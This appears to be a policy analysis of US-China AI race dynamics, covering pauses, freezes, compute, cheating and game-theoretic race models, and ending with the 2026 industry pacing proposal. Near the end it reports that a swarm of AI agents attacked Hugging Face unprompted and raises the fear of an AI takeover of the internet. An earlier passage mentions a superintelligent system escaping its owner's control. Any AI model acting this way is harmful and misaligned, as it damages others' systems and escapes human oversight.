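Only a unilateral pause by the leader lets the laggard overtake, and some Americans defend even that. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, recommends that the United States slow its own companies if China won't agree to a joint limit. But it also recommends speeding up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, so the pause would end before China got far ahead.

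A freeze keeps the trailing country in second place for as long as it lasts. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that makes it permanently second, so Washington needs a credible threat of throttling China. Such a threat would work by making China worse off without a deal than it would be in second place.

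A freeze can still help a laggard that is falling further behind. If the leader gained 16 points a year and the laggard 14, a freeze would keep the gap at 9.3 points instead of letting it grow to 19.3 in five years. If the rates were reversed, the laggard would catch up in four years and eight months, and a freeze would prevent that. McGuire thinks Beijing greatly fears falling further behind. If he is right, Chinese leaders have a reason to favor a freeze that they would not have if they expected to catch up.

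A common ceiling on capability ends in a tie if it lasts long enough, because the leader has to wait there for the laggard. The height of the ceiling affects only when the tie comes. If the two countries agreed to stop 7 points above the leader's present level, the leader would get there in six months and the laggard in fourteen. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a detailed American proposal, roughly follows this pattern. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The plan is meant to reduce the danger from AI, but few agreements would do more to help a laggard catch up.

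A ceiling on risk, by contrast, could leave one country ahead of the other. The AI Futures Project's preferred rule would limit the risk each company may run, for example to less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A country whose labs were better at safety could build more capable models under that rule.

When both countries halve their speed, the gap in points stays the same, but the trailing country takes twice as long to cover it. Whether points or months matter more depends on what the lead is for. A government that wants time to repair its software before a rival gets a dangerous hacking model would care about months, and it would gain eight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes slower progress rather than a halt, and says that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing the American lead. By this arithmetic, he is right if China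 slows down too. But in his plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries is a separate step from any deal with China, and if only that step happened, the leader would be slowing down alone.

Negotiators would also have to decide what to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that the industry has no agreed standard for this and could limit capabilities, the allocation of computing power or the use of internal resources. The choice affects which side gains. One AI Futures Project proposal would make companies spend 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving their models. The same percentages would apply to everyone, but 5 percent of a small stock of chips might be too little to train a frontier model.

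Amodei's proposal is closest to the last row of the table. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same essay asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. The laggard's 14 points a year would already include the effect of existing controls, so controls would widen the gap only if they became stricter or hurt China more over time. Anthropic expects them to hurt more. Its *2028* (2026) cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. The company competes with Chinese labs and so has a commercial interest in this policy, but Chinese experts would be right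 to see it as keeping China behind.

### Learning from the leader

The table treats each country's speed as independent of the other's, but in practice laggards learn a good deal from leaders. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways this happens. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Sometimes a rival only needs to learn that something works. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

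Leaders have kept other technologies to themselves for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They think those leads lasted because the technologies required factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, while AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers.

A pause by the leader also slows the side that is behind if that side relies on the leader's work. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. During the halt, those companies would produce no better models for China to distil and no new algorithms for it to steal.

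Gan, an economist, has turned this into a model. The laggard's progress comes partly from its own research and partly from learning, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. When the leader halts, learning is fast at first and fades as the laggard gets closer. Let *u* be the amount of progress from learning divided by the amount from the laggard's own research at the moment of the halt. If the laggard had been keeping pace and its own research runs at a constant speed, its catch-up time is the original lead multiplied by

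(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

With no learning, this equals 1, and an eight-month lead lasts eight months. If learning supplies 58 percent of the laggard's progress, *u* is about 1.4 and the lead lasts twelve months. If it supplies 80 percent, the lead lasts sixteen months.

In the 58 percent case, about 8 of the laggard's 14 points a year come from the leader and 6 from its own research. Gan shows that a leader can slow down and stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the laggard's own research. This leader could therefore unilaterally cut its speed by more than half, and the laggard would never pass it. But its lead would shrink a lot, settling at about 1.3 points if it moved at half speed.

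Learning also changes what happens when both countries slow down. If both halve their own research but the laggard keeps copying at the same rate, the gap gradually shrinks from 9.3 points towards 4.7. At the new speed, a gap of 4.7 points is still eight months, so the lead shrinks in points but stays the same in time. A slowdown that looks equal may therefore help the laggard unless it also covers distillation.

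More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for tools to pace AI development. *America First*, an essay written afterward, suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow AI everywhere without a treaty. American labs could also hold back public releases while continuing to improve their internal models, which would preserve the American lead and give Chinese labs less to copy. The essay describes this as speculation and calls for a measure of how much each foreign model derives from American ones.

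Nobody has a good measure yet of how much of a laggard's progress comes from learning from the leader. Gan's main version of the model attributes 81 percent of the laggard's initial progress to learning, but he chose the parameters to match the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time, so his figure does not independently confirm them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that learning matters so much. It compares developers' new models with their old ones and with their rivals' best, and finds that developers improve most in the skills where they lag. But once it accounts for how good a developer's old model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger new model. Weak models may just have more easy improvements available. The test could miss some learning, because it excludes any gain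 that all developers made in the same quarter.

If learning does matter, overtaking helps the laggard less than the table suggests, because once in front it has nobody to copy. In the 58 percent case, it would then gain only 6 points a year. In Gan's main version, a laggard that works secretly through a three-year mutual pause passes the halted leader. But the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the model's end point (AI better than top human experts in every field) first. So the laggard benefits only if it can use its temporary lead, for example by deploying a new cyberweapon before the leader has a defence.

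### Unequal computing power

During a freeze, both countries could keep running the models they already had, but the one with more chips could run more copies, for more companies and military units. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. A freeze would therefore preserve a larger American advantage than the gap between the best models suggests.

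Chips also accumulate during a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a single lab and finds that, after a pause, the lab passes through each later level of capability faster than it would have without one. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left over from an international agreement could lead to very rapid AI progress once the agreement ends. China and the United States would both speed up AI development then, but the United States would have far more chips.

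A long freeze could instead favour China if it used the time to improve its chip industry, which a limit on models would not restrict. In Gan's model, a laggard six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a halted leader if its own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. A laggard with as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. China could therefore come out of a freeze with the same models and the same 9.3-point gap, but a much better chance of closing it. Anthropic's figures for Huawei are evidence against this, at least for the next year.

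National totals can also be misleading because a frontier model comes from one project. The AI Futures Project's *why america wins* argues that a country with fewer chips could catch up by pooling them. When it was written, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the paper's scenario, China has 15 percent and puts 10 percent of the world's total into one national project, matching the high end of the estimate for OpenAI. A country could still pool its chips this way under a limit on national totals, but a limit on each company's computing power would make it harder.

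### Secret development

If one country secretly breaks a mutual freeze, the freeze becomes a one-sided pause. In the example, a laggard that kept going at full speed would catch up in eight months, while a leader that did so would double its lead to 18.7 points in that time. Dodge and Hochberg worry only about Chinese cheating, but Beijing has as much reason to worry about American labs, which have more chips they could use to break a freeze.

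The danger from cheating grows the longer a freeze lasts, even if the gap between the countries' declared models stays the same. In Gan's model, a laggard that starts cheating on the first day needs twelve months to catch the halted leader. If it waits a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, because it has more computing power by then. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a violation would be quick enough at the start of the freeze but too slow a year later.

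The AI Futures Project wants governments to act early to prevent "dark compute", meaning chips that no inspector monitors. Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. A trailing power that intended to cheat would want to sign a deal before inspection improved, while one that meant to comply would want good inspection of the leader.

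Restraint can help China catch up only if it limits American labs more than Chinese ones, sets a ceiling that both sides can reach, or one side doesn't comply. A government following the strategy that Dodge and Hochberg describe should press for limits on American labs alone, or for a shared ceiling, and should resist inspection. It should reject a verified freeze unless it expects to fall further behind without one.

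## Game-theoretic models of a leader and a laggard

How much a slowdown would help China depends partly on what each government expects the other to do. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will choose, to study AI races since at least 2013. Their models are relevant to two beliefs behind the trailing-power reading: that the side behind gains by calling for restraint, and that the side ahead has no reason to want it.

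### Games, equilibria and two dilemmas

A game has players, choices for each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. A payoff is a number for how much a player values the outcome. A combination of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, since reaching a better outcome may require several players to change at once.

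The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. If two countries in a prisoner's dilemma must each choose to race or hold back, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, a country wants to race only if it expects its rival to race. Both racing and both holding back are then equilibria, and to reach the second, each country must convince the other that it will hold back. A country in a trust dilemma would want to keep a promise of restraint if it were sure that its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would break the promise even then, so the promise gives its rival little reassurance.

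In a later RAND model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the size of the danger determines which of the two dilemmas the countries face. Suppose that being first to artificial general intelligence is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If one country accelerates alone, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 75 percent, a gain worth 2. But acceleration by either country also creates a danger that imposes a loss on both. If that loss is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 2, they are in a trust dilemma. No loss is large enough to make a country hold back while its rival accelerates, because in this model it would suffer the whole loss anyway.

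Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same payoffs and chances, so their model can't show how being behind changes a country's choice.

### A pause that only the leader would keep

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a race in which one country has a lead. They examine when self-interest alone would lead a country to pause work on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking). Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the paper argues that a pause is more feasible than critics think. But its mathematics also provides the clearest formal case for reading Chinese calls for restraint as the strategy of a trailing power.

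The model has five quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far ahead the leader is | 0.1 |
| σ | Uncertainty: how easily luck can override the gap | 0.1 |
| *W* | Winner's advantage: 0 if losing is as good as winning, 1 if the winner takes everything | 1 |
| *C* | Cost of losing control of superintelligence, where a safe win is worth 1 | 1 |
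| *s* | Safety level: the chance that the winner's system stays under control | 1 for a country that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and otherwise the laggard wins. In the example, *P* is 73 percent. A country that races while its rival pauses gains an edge of 1 − *s*, or 0.15, in the same units as the gap. That is more than the leader's whole lead, so a laggard that races against a pausing leader wins 62 percent of the time. A leader that races against a pausing laggard wins 92 percent of the time.

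Each country's payoff is

(chance of winning) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (chance of losing) × [*s′*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s′*)*C*]

where *s* is its own safety level and *s′* is its rival's. A country that wins gets 1 if its system stays under control and loses *C* if it does not. A country that loses the race gets 1 − *W* if the rival's system stays under control. If the rival's system escapes control, the loser also pays *C*, because the catastrophe hits everyone.

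In the example, a winner that raced gets on average 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70. If the laggard races alone, it wins 62 percent of the time, so its payoff is 0.62 × 0.70, or about 0.44. The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Leader 0.73, laggard 0.27 | Leader 0.28, laggard 0.44 |
| Leader races | Leader 0.65, laggard −0.06 | Leader 0.47, laggard 0.08 |

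The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. The leader prefers to pause if the laggard pauses and to race if the laggard races. So the laggard is in a prisoner's dilemma and the leader is in a trust dilemma. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off if both paused.

These payoffs give the laggard a reason to urge a pause it would not keep. If it persuades the leader to stop but keeps going itself, its payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.44. Dodge and Hochberg attribute roughly this plan to Beijing.

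But the leader also gains if it persuades the laggard to pause and pauses too, with its payoff rising from 0.47 to 0.73. Each country wants the other to pause, so a call for restraint does not by itself show that a country is behind. The laggard, unlike the leader, would then break the agreement. Racing exposes either country to the same 15 percent risk if it wins, but against a pausing rival it raises the laggard's chance of winning by 35 percentage points and the leader's by only 19. The leader already expects to win and has more to lose from recklessness.

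### The thresholds and the four worlds

Roussel and colleagues derive four thresholds for *C*, which is how bad a country thinks a catastrophe would be, above which the country prefers pausing to racing. In the table, *B* stands for (1 − *s*)/σ, which is 1.5 here. The last three columns give each threshold at three sizes of the gap, with the other values as before.

| Decision | It pauses if *C* is at least | Δ = 0 | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 |
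|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if the laggard pauses | [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Always pauses |
| Laggard, if the leader pauses | [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Leader, if the laggard races | [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Laggard, if the leader races | [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 16.4 |

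As the gap widens, the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. At a gap of 0.1, the leader would keep a mutual pause if *C* were as low as about 0.4, but the laggard would keep one only if *C* were at least about 2.8.

Since *W* is 1 in the example, losing the race safely is worth 0, winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *C* is 2.8, the gap between defeat and catastrophe is 2.8 times the gap between defeat and victory. People who think a catastrophe would mean human extinction would probably put *C* well above 2.8. A government that regards American supremacy as almost as bad as extinction would have a *C* near zero and would race.

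Roussel and colleagues sort the outcomes into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only equilibrium is for both countries to race. In Trust, both racing and both pausing are equilibria. In Safe Harmony, the only equilibrium is for both to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.

At a gap of 0.1, the countries are in Preemption until *C* reaches 2.8, in Trust until it reaches 4.3, and in Safe Harmony above that. Subversion appears only when the gap exceeds about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, it covers every *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6. If *C* is 2 at this gap and the laggard races, the leader gets 0.51 by pausing and 0.45 by racing, so it pauses and accepts a 38 percent chance of losing. The laggard gets 0.21 by racing and would get 0.12 by pausing.

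Subversion is the outcome that critics of Chinese diplomacy fear, in which China's government exploits a responsible American one. But the leader isn't deceived in this outcome. It knows that the laggard will race, and it pauses because the alternative is worse. The laggard doesn't have to persuade the leader of anything, so it would gain little from a diplomatic campaign for restraint.

The results depend considerably on the assumptions. At a gap of 0.1, the laggard's threshold for keeping a mutual pause falls from 2.8 to about 1.7 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, and to 1.2 if uncertainty doubles to 0.2. The threshold rises to about 4.8 if racing carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, and at that lower risk even the leader would not keep a pause when *C* is 1. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of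 AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They add that median estimates for extinction are often around 5 percent. No one has converted the American lead into the model's units, so McGuire's eight months could correspond to a gap of 0.1, 0.2 or something else.

In this formula, the laggard's reason for wanting the leader to pause also depends on the size of the gap. With *C* at 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's pause is worth 0.36 to a racing laggard, and about five-sixths of that comes from the laggard's better chance of winning. At a gap of 0.3, the pause is worth 0.24, and about half comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. At a gap of 0.5, the laggard would win only 3 percent of the time even against a paused leader, and nearly nine-tenths of the benefit comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. The trailing-power motive should therefore be strongest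 in a country close enough to overtake the leader, since a country far behind has little to gain from a slowdown except a smaller chance of disaster.

The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to careful development than to a freeze, because somebody always wins even if both countries pause. The laggard's chance of winning is 27 percent whether both pause or both race, so both countries always prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. A lasting freeze would take away that chance, and a laggard that preferred the mutual pause in the table might well refuse it. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, but in the formula it only makes the winner harder to predict.

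### Racing and pacing over time

Each country chooses only once in Roussel and colleagues' model, whereas the two players in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any moment, which is closer to the pacing that Amodei proposed. These players are companies that maximise profit, but Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

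Each company picks a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which sets a moving safety threshold. There is no danger while the most capable model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the rate of disaster rises or stays the same as the model gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. If the existing model is already above the threshold, a pause removes the danger only once safety catches up.

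Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The companies discount future profits, so a more patient company gives more weight to a disaster that may come late in the race.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In the racing pattern, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the company that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader responds in whatever way is best for it. The leader may keep racing for a while, but if the frontier is not too far above the safety threshold, it eventually pauses and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Once the companies are level and at the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, with no risk.

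Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous it is to race from the safety threshold. The right-hand column of the table uses the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples (*g* = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1).

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold | Below 0.5 |
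| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not the pattern in which both always race | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff, (1 − *g*)(α − β), is how much faster both companies' profits grow if they race instead of pacing. When the hazard is below it, racing is worth the risk. A company that slows down alone gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's capability keeps growing. If the hazard is above this higher cutoff, the leader gains by slowing down for a while against a rival that will never stop racing.

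In the middle range, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the laggard to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader races immediately, its future profits are worth 0.345 on their scale. If it slows down until the laggard draws level and the laggard then keeps racing, those profits are worth 0.340, so slowing down leaves the leader worse off. If the laggard instead switches to pacing once level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370, which makes slowing down the better choice.

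This makes it harder to infer Chinese motives from Chinese behaviour. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the laggard races until it reaches parity, and the leader has good reason to let it. This racing even helps the agreement, because a slower chase would make the leader less willing to wait. So if China urged restraint while its own labs raced to catch up, that would not prove bad faith, though many Americans would think it did. A laggard that kept racing after it drew level would show bad faith, but nobody can observe that in advance.

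The leader still gives up a lot by cooperating this way, because it ends up tied with the laggard. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both companies have the same top speed, so they don't test Amodei's combination of pacing and export controls. If the controls held the laggard's top speed below *g*, the leader could advance safely and stay ahead permanently, but the laggard would have no prospect of parity.

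Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, since racing then adds little to the speed a company can safely keep. But racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk. More rivalry reduces only the lower cutoff, which falls towards zero as β rises towards α and each company's gain becomes almost entirely the other's loss. Racing together then gains the companies almost nothing, but each is still afraid to stop alone. Two governments that care mainly about relative power are probably in that position.

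Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Companies often have stronger models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival sees a new model only after a fixed delay, during which a company can secretly race and build a lead. Whatever the delay, pacing is impossible at low hazard and possible at high hazard. In the middle range, it is possible only if the delay is short. With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest delay that allows pacing is about 0.6 of the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability.

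Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. CCTV's demand for outside audits of American companies fits the view that China's calls for restraint are a trailing power's strategy, but a laggard that intended to cooperate would also need the information from those audits.

### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most over whether the prospect of a large enough catastrophe can stop a race. Roussel and colleagues find that it can. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that players race and deploy early however large the catastrophe would be, because the fear of coming second destroys the value of waiting. Both results can follow from sensible assumptions about what a pause achieves. If a country believes that its rival will cause the disaster anyway, its own restraint doesn't make the disaster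 less likely, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its decision. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses might still win and would then build superintelligence safely, so its restraint does reduce the danger. Even so, when the gap is 0.1, the laggard will pause while the leader races only if *C* is above 13.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further than Roussel and colleagues in favour of restraint. They start from the American case for racing, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals might attack to stop the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a great power could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it could overthrow American democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing is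 so dangerous that an informed, rational government would race only if it expected its rival to do so, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each country if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then cooperate if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

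The conclusion depends on giving the lone racer a payoff of only 2. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the laggard gets more by racing alone than from a mutual pause, so it would break the pause however much it trusted the leader. Katzke and Futerman also treat the two countries as interchangeable, although the one behind has a much stronger incentive to cheat. Their illustration shows how racing can be rational when trust is absent. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 percent chance of a ruinous outcome if it lets China race alone, will build the system.

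*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race. They think people exaggerate the benefits of winning and overlook that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race. Dung later co-wrote the paper with Roussel, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, presents a gloomier model. The United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each sabotages the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike all make the rivalry worse. Conditions that could support cooperation appear only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time. Root thus agrees with Roussel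 and colleagues that cooperation has to come from fear of AI itself rather than from goodwill.

Researchers also disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) introduced a model that many later ones build on. Each team has some ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. If the teams know each other's abilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster therefore falls as the lead grows. At full enmity, the risk is 70 percent with a lead of 0.3 and zero with a lead of 1.

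In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a more hostile laggard that is fairly close will cut corners on safety to gamble on gaining an advantage. If it then catches up, the shared risk falls. Washington's policy of widening its lead could therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on whether China is close enough to gamble.

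The models also disagree about whether information makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. With two hostile teams and a moderately wide spread of abilities, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any abilities, including its own. It is 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that openness can raise or lower the risk, because countries may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and compete harder. Fudenberg and Koh favour openness about whether a rival has kept its word, because it lets a country keep its own word. An inspection agreement would reveal this, but it would also reveal how capable the rival is, which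 can tempt a country to cut corners.

One model is relevant to the claim that China discusses safety to gain access to technology. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain in which the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain can hold without an outside enforcer because the shared knowledge lets the laggard resume racing if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too wide nor too narrow.

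If Stafford and Trager are right, a laggard that asks for technology in return for restraint may be proposing an honest trade, not using safety as a pretext. But advanced chips would speed up the research that the laggard was supposed to give up, so McGuire would be right to object to trading them unless inspectors could see how China used them.

### One round, shared beliefs and single players

A one-round game makes cheating look more attractive than it usually is. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the laggard urges a pause, breaks it and never has to deal with the leader again, though they concede that a game played over time would be more realistic. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can punish each other, and Fudenberg and Koh show that the threat of a permanent race can keep both sides at a slower pace. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result for countries that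 invest year after year without knowing when artificial general intelligence will arrive. If its arrival is probably far off, and both countries gain more from steady development than from mutual acceleration, the threat of retaliation can keep both from speeding up.

The threat of punishment sustains restraint only if each country can detect cheating and has enough time left to punish it. When a breakthrough seems close, there may be no later chance to punish cheating, so the threat is a weaker deterrent. Chinese promises of restraint should therefore be easier to believe when the race has many years left than in its final year.

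Beliefs about risk matter even more. Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same *C*, and suggest dropping that assumption in future work. Under their thresholds, if the gap stays at 0.1 and the leader puts *C* at 5 while the laggard puts it at 1, the leader is above its threshold of 4.3. It therefore pauses even though the laggard races, and the laggard gets 0.44. A cynical laggard would therefore benefit from making the leader more afraid of AI. This version of the trailing-power reading fits the Chinese texts better than the usual one, because Chinese officials talk about loss of control much more than they ask anyone to slow down. But American officials probably learn to fear AI from American scientists and companies rather than from speeches in Shanghai.

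Now suppose the laggard puts *C* at 5 and the leader puts it at 1. Both countries would keep a mutual pause, but only if the leader believes the laggard is frightened. If the leader wrongly assumes that the laggard's *C* is also 1, it will expect the laggard to cheat, so it will race. In this case, accepting the trailing-power reading can lead the leader to turn down an agreement that both sides would have kept.

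The countries may also disagree about whose labs are dangerous. If Chinese leaders trust their own labs more than American ones, as the Center for American Progress suggests, they see less risk in their own racing than there is in the model. They could sincerely see no reason to slow down, but to American officials this would look the same as cynicism.

Finally, these models treat the United States and China each as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party facing an election every four years may not do what is best for the country over decades. American companies also compete with one another. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, whichever country that team is in. If the two best labs are both American, China's position has no direct effect on how careful the leader is, and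 the two labs would still have a reason to race each other even if China promised to stop completely.

### An incentive but not a motive

The models partly support the view that calls for restraint are a trailing power's strategy. Under plausible assumptions, a laggard gains if the leader pauses, and it may gain most by continuing to race. But the models also suggest that a leader could want restraint. In Roussel and colleagues' example, the leader is the more reliable partner in a pause, and in Fudenberg and Koh's high-risk case, the leader slows down for a while even if its rival never stops racing.

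None of these models can explain why a government speaks as it does, because their players choose how fast to develop AI but not what to say. A laggard that was known to be certain to cheat would also struggle to persuade anyone, so the incentive to call for a pause matters only if the leader is unsure whether the laggard would cheat.

A frightened laggard has an even larger incentive to call for a pause. At a gap of 0.1, a laggard that puts *C* at 1 gains 0.36 if the leader pauses while the laggard races on. A laggard that puts *C* at 5 gains 0.79 if both sides pause, and it would want to honor the pause. Both laggards have good reason to ask the leader to stop, and they differ only in *C*, which the models take as given.

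## The American companies' 2026 proposal to slow down, and China's answer

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed a slowdown, and some of his fiercest rivals backed him. China's foreign and commerce ministries attacked what he had written. A country that mainly wanted the United States to slow down would probably have welcomed the proposal, so the attack is some evidence that this was not China's main aim. But the evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the proposal also included much that no Chinese government would have welcomed.

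### The employees' statement and Amodei's plan

The campaign began on 28 July with *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. The signers asked Washington to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for doing this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) picked out that sentence as their core message. The signers left open when to use these tools. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes them as tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

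The statement had support at the top of the industry. A copy of the list of signatories made on the first day by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 were Anthropic employees and 330 were OpenAI employees, and most of the rest were from Google and Meta. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped word the statement (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signers acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind.

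Amodei went further in the essay he published on 12 September, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

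His plan had three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
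3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

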